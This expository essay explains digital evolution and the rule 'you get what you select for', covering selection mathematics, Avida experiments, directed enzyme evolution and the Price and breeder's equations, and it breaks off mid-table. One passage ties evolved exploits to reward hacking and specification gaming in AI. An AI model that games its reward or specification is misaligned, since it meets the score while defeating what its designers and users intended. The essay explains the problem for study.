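# Digital evolution and the rule "you get what you select for"

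## How digital evolution works

Digital evolution is evolution that runs on a computer. A program keeps a population of candidates, such as pieces of code, robot controllers or lens designs. It copies some of them with small random errors, discards others, and repeats the process with the copies. Over many rounds, this can produce candidates far better at a task than any in the starting population, without anyone working out how to do it. Engineers use the method to find designs. Biologists use it to study evolution in a setting that is easier to control and record than a living one.

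The idea goes back to the 1950s. Eiben and Schoenauer's *Evolutionary Computing* describes three schools that developed separately in the 1960s, Lawrence Fogel's and John Holland's in the United States and Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel's in Germany. Researchers began to treat them as variants of one technology only in the early 1990s. People who work with these methods advise each other that "you get what you select for". A population adapts to whatever in the set-up determines which candidates leave copies, and that is seldom exactly what the designer had in mind. The way candidates are copied and chosen explains why this happens and why it surprises experienced people.

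*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's three conditions for evolution: replication, variation, and differential fitness, which means that some variants leave more copies than others. Evolution happens wherever all three hold, so it doesn't require DNA. A computer can replicate a data structure by copying it in memory and introduce variation by changing the copy at random. Any rule for choosing which structures get copied provides differential fitness.

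### The loop

Suppose an engineer wants a stable gait for a legged robot, an example that Lehman and colleagues use. The program goes through these steps.

1. It fills a population, perhaps a few hundred strong, with random genomes. Here a genome is a list of numbers that sets one robot's controller.
2. It turns each genome into the thing that the genome encodes. A simulator runs a robot with those numbers in its controller, and the robot walks, shuffles or topples.
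3. It scores what happened. The formula or test that does this is the *fitness function*; in this case it could be the distance the robot covers before it falls.
4. It picks parents, favouring high scores. One candidate can be a parent many times over, and in many schemes a weak candidate still has some chance.
5. It copies the parents' genomes with changes. *Mutation* alters a single genome, for instance by adding a small random number to one of its entries. *Recombination*, or crossover, builds a child out of pieces of two parents.
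6. It puts the offspring in place of some or all of the old population and goes back to step 2. It stops when the computing time runs out or when the best score has stopped improving.

Steps 4 and 5 have opposite effects, because choosing the best designs makes the population more alike and mutation makes it more varied. If the effect of choosing outweighs mutation too early, the whole population gets stuck in one small region of the possible designs, which practitioners call premature convergence. If mutations are too large, offspring no longer resemble their parents and the search becomes a random walk. Eiben and Schoenauer admit that there is little theory on how to set the balance, so most people find it by running dozens of trials.

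Eiben and Schoenauer report that in most real problems, computing fitness (step 3) takes 99% of the total effort. They add that the fitness function is very often the only information about the problem in the algorithm. In the robot example, steps 4 to 6 would be the same if the engineer wanted a lens. The engineer wants a *stable* gait, but the algorithm receives this only as a distance in metres. Anything the distance doesn't capture will be missing unless the simulator supplies it.

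### Genotype and phenotype

Biologists distinguish an organism's *genotype*, all its genetic material, from its *phenotype*, its observable traits. The robot's genotype is its list of numbers, and its phenotype is the way it walks. The program copies and mutates genotypes, but it scores phenotypes. It has no information about what each number does, so it passes on every number in a successful genotype, including those that contributed nothing.

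A genotype can encode its phenotype directly or indirectly. In a simple optimisation problem, the genotype may be the answer itself, written as a string of bits. In other systems it is more like a recipe that the program follows to grow a body and a nervous system, so changing one number may alter every limb. In either case, a small change to the genotype can leave the phenotype untouched or ruin it, and the designer usually cannot tell which without running the program.

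### Selection with and without a written goal

A horse breeder who mates the fastest horses practises artificial selection, because the breeder chooses the criterion. A robot engineer does the same with a fitness function, and most engineering uses of digital evolution work this way.

The alternative resembles natural selection, and nobody specifies a target. The population consists of *digital organisms*, programs that copy themselves and compete for processor time or memory space. Those that copy themselves sooner or more reliably leave more descendants, and the rest disappear. "Fitness" therefore means something different in the two approaches. To the engineer, it is a score that the program computes and then uses to allocate offspring. For a digital organism, it is the rate at which it actually reproduces, which an experimenter measures by observation.

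Avida is the most widely used system of the second kind. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* recounts that Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created it at the California Institute of Technology in 1993. Some years earlier, the ecologist Thomas Ray had seen parasitic programs evolve in a system called Tierra. An Avida organism is a list of simple instructions with its own virtual processor. To reproduce, it must copy the list into a new region of memory, one instruction at a time, and the copying occasionally substitutes a random instruction for the right one. The offspring then overwrites any organism in the spot where it lands. According to *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*, any sequence of instructions is a valid program, so a mutation can make a program useless but never syntactically invalid.

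Avida can also include goals written by the experimenter, who can reward an organism with extra processor cycles for carrying out a chosen calculation, such as adding two numbers. An organism with more cycles copies itself faster. In *The genotype-phenotype map of an evolving digital organism*, Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues (2017) describe these rewards as a second selective pressure, in addition to the pressure to replicate efficiently.

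Fortuna and colleagues use "digital evolution" only for self-replicating programs, while Lehman and colleagues use it for any system in which both the evolutionary algorithm and the genetic material are digital. The advice about selection applies to all of these systems.

### The main kinds of system

The classic *genetic algorithm*, invented by Holland, works on strings of bits. It relies heavily on crossover, while mutation flips an occasional bit. *Evolution strategies*, developed by Rechenberg and Schwefel, work on lists of real numbers and change them by adding random noise. Their characteristic feature is that the typical size of the noise is also in the genome and evolves with the rest of it, although the fitness function does not score it directly.

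*Genetic programming* evolves computer programs or formulas, usually in the form of trees that can grow and shrink. A common fitness function is the number of tests that a program passes.

*Evolutionary robotics* applies the loop to robots. Most of the work evolves controllers, as *Challenges and Opportunities of Evolutionary Robotics* (2007) noted, and some researchers also evolve the body. *Learning Locomotion Skills in Evolvable Robots* (2020) still described systems that evolve both together as rare and confined to simulation.

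### How fast selection works

*Selection pressure* is the degree to which a better score leads to more offspring. A designer sets it largely through the rule for picking parents. The most common rule today is the tournament, in which the program draws a few candidates at random, makes the best of them a parent, and repeats until it has enough parents. *Untangling the Effects of Down-Sampling and Selection in Genetic Programming* (2023) attributes the tournament's popularity to its simplicity and efficiency, and notes that larger tournaments increase selection pressure.

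Take tournaments of two, the gentlest version. Let p be the share of the population that belongs to the best type. A tournament fails to pick the best type only if both candidates drawn are of other types, and the chance of that is (1 − p)^2. So in the next generation the best type's share is

p' = 1 − (1 − p)^2

which equals 2p − p^2. While p is small the second term hardly matters and the share doubles every generation. The share of everything else simply gets squared each time, so after t generations it is (1 − p)^(2^t), with p the starting share. A type that begins at 1 in 1,000 fares as follows.

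| Generation | Share of the best type |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 3.2% |
| 8 | 22.6% |
| 10 | 64.1% |
| 12 | 98.3% |
| 13 | 99.97% |

For the first five generations, someone glancing at the population would probably miss the new type. Eight generations later, almost nothing else is left. The calculation doesn't include how much better the best type is, or why. A robot that beats its rivals by a millimetre takes over as quickly as one that beats them by a mile, and so does one that wins because it has found an error in the simulator.

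The calculation assumes a population large enough that actual shares stay close to expected ones. It also leaves out mutation and recombination, so copies are exact and no better type appears. The first assumption matters most when only one individual is of the best type. In a population of 1,000, with 1,000 tournaments of two, that individual has about a 13.5% chance of never being drawn in the first generation, in which case its type is lost. Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini (2025) study this kind of luck, which biologists call genetic drift, in *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms*.

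The squaring argument comes from Goldberg and Deb, in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, who used it to compare methods of choosing parents. Their yardstick was the *takeover time*. Günter Rudolph defines it as the expected number of rounds of selection before a population that began with one copy of its best individual contains nothing else. A short takeover time means strong selection pressure. For tournaments of size s in a population of n, Goldberg and Deb obtain approximately

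t = (ln n + ln ln n) / ln s

With n = 1,000 and s = 2, this gives about 12.8 generations, which agrees with the table. Tournaments of four halve that to 6.4.

An older method gives each candidate a chance of becoming a parent proportional to its score. Suppose 1,000 candidates have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best candidate scores barely higher than the second best, so it gets barely more offspring, and by Goldberg and Deb's formula for this case, its copies would need roughly 6,900 generations to take over the population. Under tournaments of two, which depend only on how candidates rank, the same population would need 13. The fitness function is the same in both cases, so knowing it is not enough to predict what selection will do.

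Goldberg and Deb warn against reading these figures as the time a real run needs to find the best possible design. Selection alone can only spread the best design already present. Better designs have to come from mutation and recombination, and that can take far longer.

### Why a fully specified algorithm can surprise its author

The outcome of a digital evolution program can surprise its programmer, which seems odd because she wrote every line of the code. Even the random numbers usually come from a formula, so a run that starts from the same seed repeats exactly.

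Lehman and colleagues reply that, by a well-known result in theoretical computer science, the outcome of many programs can't be predicted without running them. This is true, but I think it matters less here than it seems to. The theorem rules out a shortcut that works for all programs, but it doesn't show that any particular evolutionary run is unpredictable, and plenty of runs turn out as the researchers expected.

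The number of possibilities is a better explanation. Fortuna and colleagues studied Avida organisms 100 instructions long, with 26 possible instructions at each position. That makes 26^100 genotypes, or about 3 × 10^141. They classed the organisms by which of nine logical operations each could perform, which allows 2^9 = 512 phenotypes. They had to draw 1.5 billion random genotypes to find 1,000 organisms that could copy themselves, and none of those could perform any of the operations. Yet when the researchers let 1,000 populations evolve from these organisms, with rewards for the operations, all 512 phenotypes appeared, though two of them each appeared in only one population. No one could have told which operations an organism would perform just by reading its code, because the effect of an instruction depends on the others around it. Two organisms with the same phenotype could differ at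 all 100 positions.

Evolution can surprise researchers even in a small genetic space. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici, whose work Lehman and colleagues describe, evolved real robots with two wheels and two light sensors to drive towards a lamp. The genome held only the strengths of the connections between sensors and wheels. The two researchers wanted to know whether evolution would find the textbook solution, in which the robot steers smoothly by comparing its left and right sensors, but often it didn't. Some robots reversed into the light, and others reached it by spinning in lopsided circles. Analysis showed that the textbook solution needed a delicate balance among the connections, so only a tiny fraction of possible genomes produced it, while an enormous range of settings produced some form of spinning. Spinning also kept working at high motor speeds, where the textbook method could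 not correct itself quickly enough.

Watson and Ficici knew what their criterion was, but any candidate that met it could pass, including ones they hadn't thought of. Which of the passing candidates a run produces depends on how common each is among the genomes and how easily mutation reaches it, and neither factor appears in the code.

The spinning robots look almost inevitable once explained, but the researchers had to write their fitness functions before they knew what would evolve. Lehman and colleagues, who collected 32 such stories, caution readers that people overestimate how predictable an event was once they know the outcome. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) has since extended the collection to machine learning in general.

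## What "you get what you select for" means

The phrase comes from biochemistry, not computing. In the *directed evolution* of proteins, an experimenter mutates the gene for a protein, lets microbes produce the variants, keeps those that do best on some test, and then mutates their genes again. Lehman and colleagues call "you get what you select for" the first rule of this field and credit it to the protein engineers Peisajovich and Tawfik (2007). Frances Arnold, a chemical engineer who shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for her work on enzymes, used an older version, "you get what you screen for", in a 1998 article. In her Nobel lecture, *Innovation by Evolution* (2018), she calls it the fundamental rule from which she started.

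Lehman and colleagues use "select" for two procedures that protein engineers distinguish, screening and selection. *Selection platforms for directed evolution in synthetic biology* defines screening as testing variants one after another, and selection as testing a whole population in parallel. For example, an experimenter can screen variants by measuring each one's activity in its own small well, or select among them by setting up conditions in which only cells with a working variant survive. By this usage, a genetic algorithm with a fitness function is a form of screening, because the program scores its candidates individually, while the competition among self-copying programs in Avida is closer to selection.

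### How the rule shaped an experiment

In the late 1980s Arnold's group set out to make subtilisin E, an enzyme that cuts up other proteins, work in high concentrations of dimethylformamide (DMF). At those concentrations of the organic solvent, the enzyme normally loses most of its activity. The group mutated the gene at random, measured the variants' activity with a little DMF present, and combined the mutations that helped. Keqin Chen, a member of the group, then repeated the cycle with more and more solvent. According to the Nobel Prize committee (2018), there were four rounds. The final enzyme worked as well in 60% DMF as the original did in none, and Arnold reports that it was 256 times as active as the original at that concentration.

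Nobody could have designed this enzyme in advance. The helpful mutations were on loops around the part of the enzyme where the reaction happens, and the group could not explain why they helped. Only the test guided the enzyme's evolution, so the choice of test mattered a great deal.

Microbiologists would normally have selected by survival, putting the mutated genes into bacteria that need the enzyme to grow and seeing which ones grew. One such experiment can search thousands or even millions of variants. Arnold's group instead measured variants on 96-well plates or petri dishes, and could manage only a few thousand. That was enough to search thoroughly only among sequences one or two mutations away from the parent. A good mutation might only double the activity, so the measurements also had to be precise enough to detect small gains.

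Arnold accepted these drawbacks because growth didn't measure what she wanted, which was enzymes for human uses. Such enzymes might have to work in conditions foreign to a cell, act on new substances or make one specific product. Bacteria do not grow in 60% DMF, so a survival test could have selected only for enzymes that help a cell live in water, and an enzyme can do that well but be useless in solvent.

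Arnold didn't run a survival selection alongside her screen, so the subtilisin result does not prove that one would have failed. But Tomkova, Mirossay and Sedlak (2026) report in *Directed evolution of enzymes at the crossroads of tradition and innovation* that enzyme engineers still rely primarily on screens, as Arnold did. Selection from very large collections has worked well for binders, which are proteins that stick to a chosen target. This fits the rule, since an experimenter can select for sticking more or less directly.

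### The goal, the score and what decides

"What you select for" can have three meanings, and much of the confusion about the rule comes from switching between them. The *intended goal* is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone has written it down. The *fitness function* produces the score. The *effective selection criterion* is everything in the set-up that affects how many descendants a candidate leaves, including the fitness function, any bugs in the simulator, the test conditions, the rule for picking parents, and how copying changes the offspring.

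The engineer in the earlier example wants a steady gait and uses distance as the fitness function. Each controller has offspring in proportion to the distance it covers. Mutation ruins some of the offspring, which topple at once, score zero and leave no descendants. The rest walk exactly like their parent. The population has three controllers, with the invented figures below.

| Controller | Gait | Distance | Offspring that still walk | Distance × share |
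|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Steady | 8 m | 60% | 4.8 |
| B | Lurching | 10 m | 50% | 5.0 |
| C | Lurching | 9 m | 80% | 7.2 |

The engineer would choose A and the fitness function ranks B first, but C takes over the population because the last column determines how fast each type multiplies. C gains on B by a factor of 7.2 / 5.0 = 1.44 every generation, so if they start in equal numbers, C outnumbers B by about 38 to 1 after ten generations. Many programs also save the best-scoring candidate, in which case the engineer could still retrieve B, but neither B nor C has the steady gait she wants.

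Protein engineers have run into both gaps. Plants capture carbon dioxide with an enzyme called Rubisco, which researchers would like to improve. They make bacteria produce a second enzyme, PRK, whose product poisons the cell unless Rubisco uses it up. The goal is better Rubisco, but the test is whether a colony grows, and a cell can also survive by no longer making PRK. *Directed Evolution of an Improved Rubisco* reports that false positives in one version of the system arose mainly this way, when a mobile piece of DNA interrupted the production of PRK.

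The remedy was to fuse PRK to a protein that protects the cell from an antibiotic, and then to add the antibiotic, so that a cell without PRK dies anyway. This blocked the known escape route. Yet in a newer bacterial strain, about 0.04% of cells still grew when they should not have. That would amount to 400 colonies from a million cells, and a real improvement in Rubisco may be rarer. The researchers sequenced the introduced DNA from eight of the colonies and found no changes. This was evidence that something other than better Rubisco was allowing the cells to grow, but the researchers did not know what it was.

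In *phage display*, unintended selection can occur during copying. A phage is a virus that infects bacteria, and each phage in the experiment carries an antibody fragment on its surface and the gene for that fragment inside. Experimenters expose a large collection of phages to a target, wash away those that do not stick, and multiply the rest in bacteria before the next round. *High-Throughput Monoclonal Antibody Discovery from Phage Libraries* describes two sources of false positives. Some phages stick to the apparatus instead of the target. Others multiply faster in the bacteria, so they become common even though the binding test gives them no advantage. A better binding test would remove some of the phages that stick to the apparatus, but the faster-multiplying phages would still gain an advantage during copying.

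### A truism, a warning and a false guarantee

If "what you select for" means the effective criterion, the rule is that variants that leave more copies become more common. This is nearly true by definition, but it also requires offspring to resemble their parents. Suppose the simulator puts each robot on randomly generated ground. A mediocre controller that lands on a smooth patch will score well and have extra offspring, but they will inherit the controller, not the patch. Chance also affects which variants spread, as the tournament example showed.

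The rule is nearly a truism, but it does rule out any direct influence of the designer's wishes. If a steady gait and an unsteady one cover the same distance and survive mutation equally well, the steady one has no advantage, however much the designer prefers it. Her preference affects the outcome only if something in the set-up implements it.

The rule also means that a trait's later usefulness cannot explain why it spread. In an Avida experiment that Lehman and colleagues recount, Richard Lenski and colleagues studied the evolution of a function called EQU, which determines whether two 32-bit numbers are equal. Some of the mutations on the way to EQU were harmful when they appeared, and two of them cut fitness by half. Each of those two produced a genome in which a later mutation could complete the function. The later benefit did not yet exist, so it could not have helped the damaged organisms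 reproduce. They left descendants despite the damage, and one of those descendants happened to acquire the mutation that completed EQU.

When the same unwanted trait spreads in run after run, either something in the set-up favours it or mutation keeps producing it. A programmer who says that the population "should" have evolved differently has described her own set-up wrongly, and it makes sense for her to look for the error.

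People who quote the rule usually mean it as a warning that you will get what the score rewards rather than what you intended. This reading is an empirical claim about how badly designers tend to write fitness functions. Lehman and colleagues think that experimenters often overestimate how well a number captures the quality they want, and that a loophole is often easier to reach than the quality itself. For instance, when Karl Sims rewarded simulated creatures for speed over the ground, they evolved to be tall and fell over. Lehman and colleagues consider this kind of mismatch the most common source of surprise in digital evolution. They may well be right, but that doesn't establish what proportion of all runs go wrong.

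Many runs produce what the experimenter wanted. In the 1990s, professional designers told Peter Bentley that evolution could not invent even a table, partly because nobody could write a meaningful fitness function for one. Bentley wrote separate tests for whether a design had a flat top, stood upright under a load and was light enough to carry. His system produced several kinds of table, including one with four legs and one with a small heavy base. Somebody built one of the designs, and it remained in use for nearly two decades. An object that passes all of Bentley's tests is nearly a table, so there was little room for an exploit. Arnold's screen also closely matched her goal, because it measured the enzyme's activity in the solvent where she wanted it to work.

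So the warning is good advice wherever a test only stands in for the real goal, though it isn't a universal law. *Rapid and High-Throughput Evaluation of Diverse Configurations of Engineered Lysins* gives an example from medicine. Lysins are enzymes that break open bacteria. Researchers want lysins that will work in a patient, but they test them in a dish, and the choice of test affects which lysin ranks highest. In the work the paper describes, Röhrig and colleagues found large differences between three tests: one counts surviving bacteria over time, one measures how fast a cloudy culture clears, and one looks for clear spots on a layer of bacteria. They combined the results in a weighted score. This makes it harder for a lysin to rank highest because of a quirk in one test, but the weights are a further choice, and a patient's blood or lungs may still differ from all the dishes.

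The rule does not guarantee that designers get exactly what they select for and nothing else, even when the fitness function contains no mistakes. One possibility is that they get nothing. EQU evolved in only about half of Lenski's replicate Avida populations, and in the other half, selection had no working EQU to spread. In the laboratory, a good variant can also appear and then get lost. *Selection platforms for directed evolution in synthetic biology* attributes such false negatives to a broken link between a protein's performance and the gene that encodes it, so the experimenter fails to recover the gene even though the protein works.

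Designers also get things they didn't select for. Animal breeders know this from the side effects of breeding, and genetic programmers know it from bloat, the growth of code that does nothing. Peter Krcah noticed a small fin that looked like a deliberate refinement on the back of one of his simulated swimmers. It was what remained of a large random block that an early mutation had added to the body. The block later got in the way of swimming, so over many generations selection for speed shrank it to the smallest size allowed and shifted it to where it did least harm. It never disappeared because Krcah's program had no mutation that could remove a body part completely.

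A trait can persist even when selection acts against it. In Aevol, another system of digital organisms, researchers let individuals secrete a substance that benefits everyone nearby but reduces the producer's fitness. They kept this penalty small until secretion evolved, then increased it. Most populations quickly lost the genes for secretion, but some kept them, and did so consistently when the researchers repeated the high-penalty stage from the same starting population. In those populations, the secretion genes frequently overlapped with essential metabolic genes, which used the same stretch of genome but were read differently. A mutation that stopped secretion was therefore likely to damage the metabolism too.

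The rule still holds here for whole genomes if the effective criterion includes the damage that such mutations do, since the genomes that left more copies became common. But the guarantee concerns a single trait, and the set-up copies the whole genome, so a designer can favour or penalise one trait and still get whatever comes attached to it.

### Four neighbouring ideas

Lehman and colleagues mention Goodhart's law and Campbell's law when they discuss evolved candidates that satisfy a fitness function as written but not as intended. Both laws overlap with "you get what you select for" when it is read as a warning, but they are claims about different things.

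The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in the 1970s, in work on monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities try to use it for control. Goodhart's law applies only to a regularity that held before anyone acted on it. "You get what you select for" doesn't require an earlier regularity, and it also applies when the measure stays reliable. If a breeder picks horses with an accurate stopwatch and gets faster horses, the rule holds and the stopwatch is still a reliable measure of speed.

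Campbell's law is the social scientist Donald Campbell's argument that the more a quantitative indicator counts in social decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the process it should monitor. A teacher whose pay depends on exam results, for example, may start drilling pupils for the exam. The teacher responds to the indicator by changing behavior, but selection doesn't require any individual to respond. The population changes when some members leave more copies than others. A robot controller can stay unchanged through all its trials while its descendants replace those of other controllers.

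The management scholar Steven Kerr published "On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B" in 1975. One of his examples is a university that hopes for good teaching but rewards research. In the terms used here, Kerr's folly is a gap between the intended goal and the fitness function. Selection can also go wrong after the fitness function is chosen. The Rubisco researchers wanted a better enzyme and built a test to reward one, but the surplus colonies passed it by other biological means. In the robot example, controller C beats B even though the engineer's formula ranks B higher. A manager who corrected the reward would still have to check what the rest of the set-up rewards.

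In statistics and machine learning, a model *overfits* when it picks up accidents of the examples used to build it and then does worse on fresh examples of the same kind. Enough examples will prevent overfitting, but no number of them will correct a fitness function that measures the wrong thing. For example, a gait that evolves on one patch of simulated ground may come to depend on a particular bump. Testing each controller on 10,000 patches will remove that dependence, but the robots will still lurch as long as lurching covers more distance on the average patch.

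Two terms from AI research are closer to the warning. *Reward hacking* means earning a reward in a way the designer did not intend. The term is used mainly in reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to earn a numerical reward. *Specification gaming* means meeting an objective as written without achieving its purpose. Both describe the same thing as an exploit in digital evolution, where a candidate scores well in a way the designer would reject. Lehman and colleagues offer their stories of misspecified fitness functions to AI safety researchers as further examples of how hard it is to predict what an incentive will encourage.

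Outside that overlap, each term covers cases the other does not. Reinforcement learning can train a single program, with no population or copying, and that program can still hack its reward. Selection can also produce something unwanted without anything gaming the score. For example, the fast-breeding phages do not need to pass the binding test any better than their rivals, and controller C scores a metre less than B.

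## What selection changes, in equations

One equation covers both Controller C and the fast-breeding phages, which have little in common except that they left more copies than their rivals. It comes from George Price, an American chemist who had turned to evolutionary theory. In *Selection and Covariance*, Price (1970) presented his work as a mathematical treatment of selection in general, with genetics as an application. The equation gives the change in a trait's average from one generation to the next, using only each individual's trait value, its number of offspring, and the difference in the trait between those offspring and their parent.

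### The Price equation

*Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (Frank, 2012) derives the equation from these definitions for a population with members labelled i = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

- q_i is the share of the parent population that has label i.
- w_i is the fitness of i, here its number of offspring, and w̄ is the average fitness.
- z_i is the value of the trait in i. The trait can be anything measurable, such as height. The parents' average is z̄.
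- q_i' is the share of the next generation that descends from i. It equals q_i w_i / w̄.
- z_i' is the average value of the trait among the offspring of i, and Δz_i = z_i' − z_i is how far they differ from their parent.
- Δz̄ is the change in the population's average.

The definition of q_i' is unusual because it counts offspring by descent rather than by resemblance. If a tall creature has short offspring, they still count towards the tall creature's share.

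The change in the average is the offspring's average minus the parents':

Δz̄ = Σ q_i' z_i' − Σ q_i z_i

Adding and subtracting Σ q_i' z_i splits this into two sums:

Δz̄ = Σ (q_i' − q_i) z_i + Σ q_i' Δz_i

Replacing q_i' by q_i w_i / w̄ then gives the usual form:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and the trait, which is the average of wz minus w̄z̄. It is positive when individuals with more of the trait tend to have more offspring. E means the average over all parents. The covariance term is the change due to selection, and the E term is the change due to imperfect transmission, weighted by how many offspring each parent has.

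Karl Sims's falling creatures make a convenient example. Suppose there are four of them, with these invented figures.

| Creature | Height | Offspring | Offspring's average height |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 m | 0 | – |
| 2 | 1 m | 1 | 1 m |
| 3 | 2 m | 1 | 2 m |
| 4 | 4 m | 2 | 3.5 m |

The parents average 2 m in height and one offspring each. The covariance is (0 + 1 + 2 + 8) / 4 − 2 = 0.75, so selection adds 0.75 m. The tallest creature's two offspring are each 0.5 m shorter than their parent, so transmission subtracts 2 × 0.5 / 4 = 0.25 m. The average should rise by 0.5 m, and the four offspring do average 2.5 m.

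If offspring match their parents on average at every level of parental fitness, the transmission part is zero and the equation reduces to Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄. Average fitness is positive, so the trait's average rises if the trait covaries positively with the number of offspring and falls if it covaries negatively, whatever the designer intended.

The trait doesn't have to cause the extra offspring. Height would rise just as much if it occurred in the same genomes as a gene that exploited a bug. It could also rise by genetic drift, since w counts the offspring that individuals actually had.

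Frank also writes the covariance as a slope times a variance, Cov(w, z) = b Var(z), where b is the slope of the line that best predicts offspring number from the trait. If every member of the population has the same value of the trait, Var(z) is zero and no reward will change the trait. In the Avida populations that never evolved EQU, for example, no organism performed EQU, so the reward for it had no effect.

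Some theorists think the equation achieves very little. Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield, whom Frank quotes, call it the equivalent of a tautology. They cite with approval Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues, who compare it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice that to win you must score one goal more than your opponent. Frank replies that he had called it a mathematical tautology himself, meaning that it expresses the same quantity in another form, as much useful mathematics does.

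The equation can't be wrong, so it can't by itself predict anything about a particular program. It also can't follow a population for several generations, because someone has to measure or model the covariance again after each round of selection. But it shows a designer that an unwanted change in a trait can arise either because the trait is correlated with having more offspring or because copying changes it.

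### When copying does the work

A trait's average can stop rising even when selection for it is strong. In *Evolution of music by public choice*, MacCallum, Mauch and colleagues (2012) bred short loops of sound that mutated and recombined. Over 2,513 generations, 6,931 listeners rated the loops, and the ratings determined which ones reproduced. The loops quickly became more musical, then progress slowed. The researchers used the Price equation to trace most of the slowdown to less faithful transmission, meaning that good loops increasingly failed to pass on what made them good.

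Scientific American's *How Listeners Shape the Evolution of Music* gives two likely reasons why the curve went flat. Recombination may have separated genes that worked well together, or pleasing music may be so delicate that most mutations spoil it. Changing the rates of mutation and recombination was a more promising remedy than asking listeners to rate more strictly, though someone who saw only the curve might have blamed the listeners. Armand Leroi, one of the researchers, wanted to try changing those rates.

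Changes caused by copying can also be mistaken for the effects of selection. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* describes a hypothetical tradition in which songs become simpler with every generation of singers. Selection for simple songs could cause this, but singers may also just simplify whatever they learn, which would make songs simpler even if every singer had the same number of pupils. The paper argues that biologists can usually dismiss this second possibility for genes, because selection is the only plausible source of such steady change. Designers of digital evolution can't dismiss it so easily, because they write the mutation procedure themselves. If the procedure adds body parts more often than it removes them, bodies will grow even when size doesn't affect the score.

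### The breeder's equation

Plant and animal breeders want a forecast, and for a single trait they use

R = h²S

S, the *selection differential*, is how far the chosen parents' average lies above the whole population's average. R, the *response*, is how far their offspring's average lies above that same population average. The *heritability*, h², is the share of the trait's variance that comes from the summed effects of individual genes. Suppose a flock averages 200 eggs a year and a breeder picks parents that average 240, with the cockerels' values estimated from their relatives. If heritability is 0.25, the daughters should average 200 + 0.25 × 40 = 210.

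This follows from the Price equation if we also assume that offspring inherit, on average, a fraction h² of their parents' advantage. The selection part is S, or 40 eggs. Offspring lose, on average, the remaining fraction (1 − h²) of the advantage, so the transmission part is −(1 − h²)S, or −30 eggs. The sum is h²S, or 10 eggs.

In digital evolution, copying is often exact apart from mutation, so heritability can be close to 1 if the test gives the same result every time. Heritability is lower when the test involves chance, such as a walk over random terrain.

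*The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* (Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues, 2014) uses an equivalent form, in which the response is the intensity of selection, times the accuracy of the selection criterion, times the standard deviation of the genetic values that the breeder wants to improve. Intensity measures how picky the breeder is. Accuracy is the correlation between the criterion and those genetic values, and unlike heritability it can be negative. When it is, more intense selection makes those values worse faster.

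### Traits that come along

Selection for one trait can change others, which breeders call a *correlated response*. The many-trait version of the breeder's equation is

Δz = Gβ

Here Δz lists the changes in the average of each trait. The list β contains the *selection gradients*: each one is the increase in relative fitness (fitness divided by its average) for one extra unit of that trait, with the other traits held fixed. G is a table of genetic variances and covariances. For two traits, the equation amounts to

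Δz₁ = G₁₁β₁ + G₁₂β₂

Δz₂ = G₁₂β₁ + G₂₂β₂

The variances G₁₁ and G₂₂ measure how much heritable variation each trait has. The covariance G₁₂ measures how much the two traits vary together, which can happen because the same genes affect both or because certain genes tend to occur together in a genome.

Suppose trait one is a robot's speed and trait two is its steadiness, each measured in units of its own genetic standard deviation, so both variances are 1. Suppose also that their covariance is −0.5, so genes for speed tend to make the robot less steady. The engineer rewards speed with a gradient of β₁ = 0.4 and ignores steadiness, so β₂ = 0. Speed then rises by 1 × 0.4 = 0.4, and steadiness falls by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

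Steadiness has fallen although the fitness function doesn't penalise it. The engineer could hold it constant by rewarding it too, with a gradient of 0.2, since −0.5 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.2 = 0. But then speed rises by only 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3, a quarter less than before. With a deadline to meet, she would be tempted to leave steadiness out of the fitness function.

These figures describe one generation. Multiplying them by ten to predict ten generations would be risky because selection and mutation change G. The equation also works best when many genes have small effects that add up, as breeders usually assume. In a digital organism, changing a single instruction may disable the whole program, and the variances and covariances in G then predict later evolution poorly.

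### A noisy score

A score can mislead a designer even if it is right on average. Suppose each candidate's score is its goal value (how good it really is) plus an independent random error, and the goal values and errors both follow bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1. The scores then have variance 2 and standard deviation √2, about 1.41.

The engineer keeps the top 10% of scores. The top tenth of a bell curve averages 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen candidates' scores average 1.755 × 1.41, or about 2.48. Half of the variance in scores comes from the goal, so on average half of their excess score does too. The candidates therefore average only about 1.24 on the goal itself, compared with 1.755 if the measure had been perfect. This calculation is the breeder's equation with S = 2.48 and ½ in place of h².

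If the engineer tests the chosen candidates again, their average score will drop to about 1.24, even though the candidates are no worse than before. The first round favoured candidates with lucky errors, which do not carry over to the second test.

Noise makes selection less effective, but in this model it never makes stricter selection harmful. Keeping the top 0.1% instead of the top 10% raises the average goal value from 1.24 to about 2.38. Averaging four independent tests per candidate also helps, raising the top 10%'s average to about 1.57. Breeders do something similar when they judge an animal partly by its relatives. According to *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding*, the best index for animals that don't affect each other gives more weight to the family's average as heritability falls, because that average evens out environmental effects.

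### A rare exploit

Exploits behave differently because repeating the test does not remove them. Suppose 1 variant in 1,000 is an exploit and scores higher than any variant that is not. The chance that N independent trials include at least one exploit is 1 − 0.999^N. For 100 trials this is 9.5%, so an engineer who tests her fitness function on 100 variants will probably see no exploit. For 10,000 trials it is more than 99.99%.

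More searching can therefore give a worse result. Suppose every honest variant's score equals its goal value, and these values again follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose also that an exploit is worth 0 to the engineer, the same as an average honest variant. If she keeps only the top scorer, she can expect the following:

| Trials | Chance of an exploit | Average goal value of the top scorer |
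|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.52 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 1.19 |
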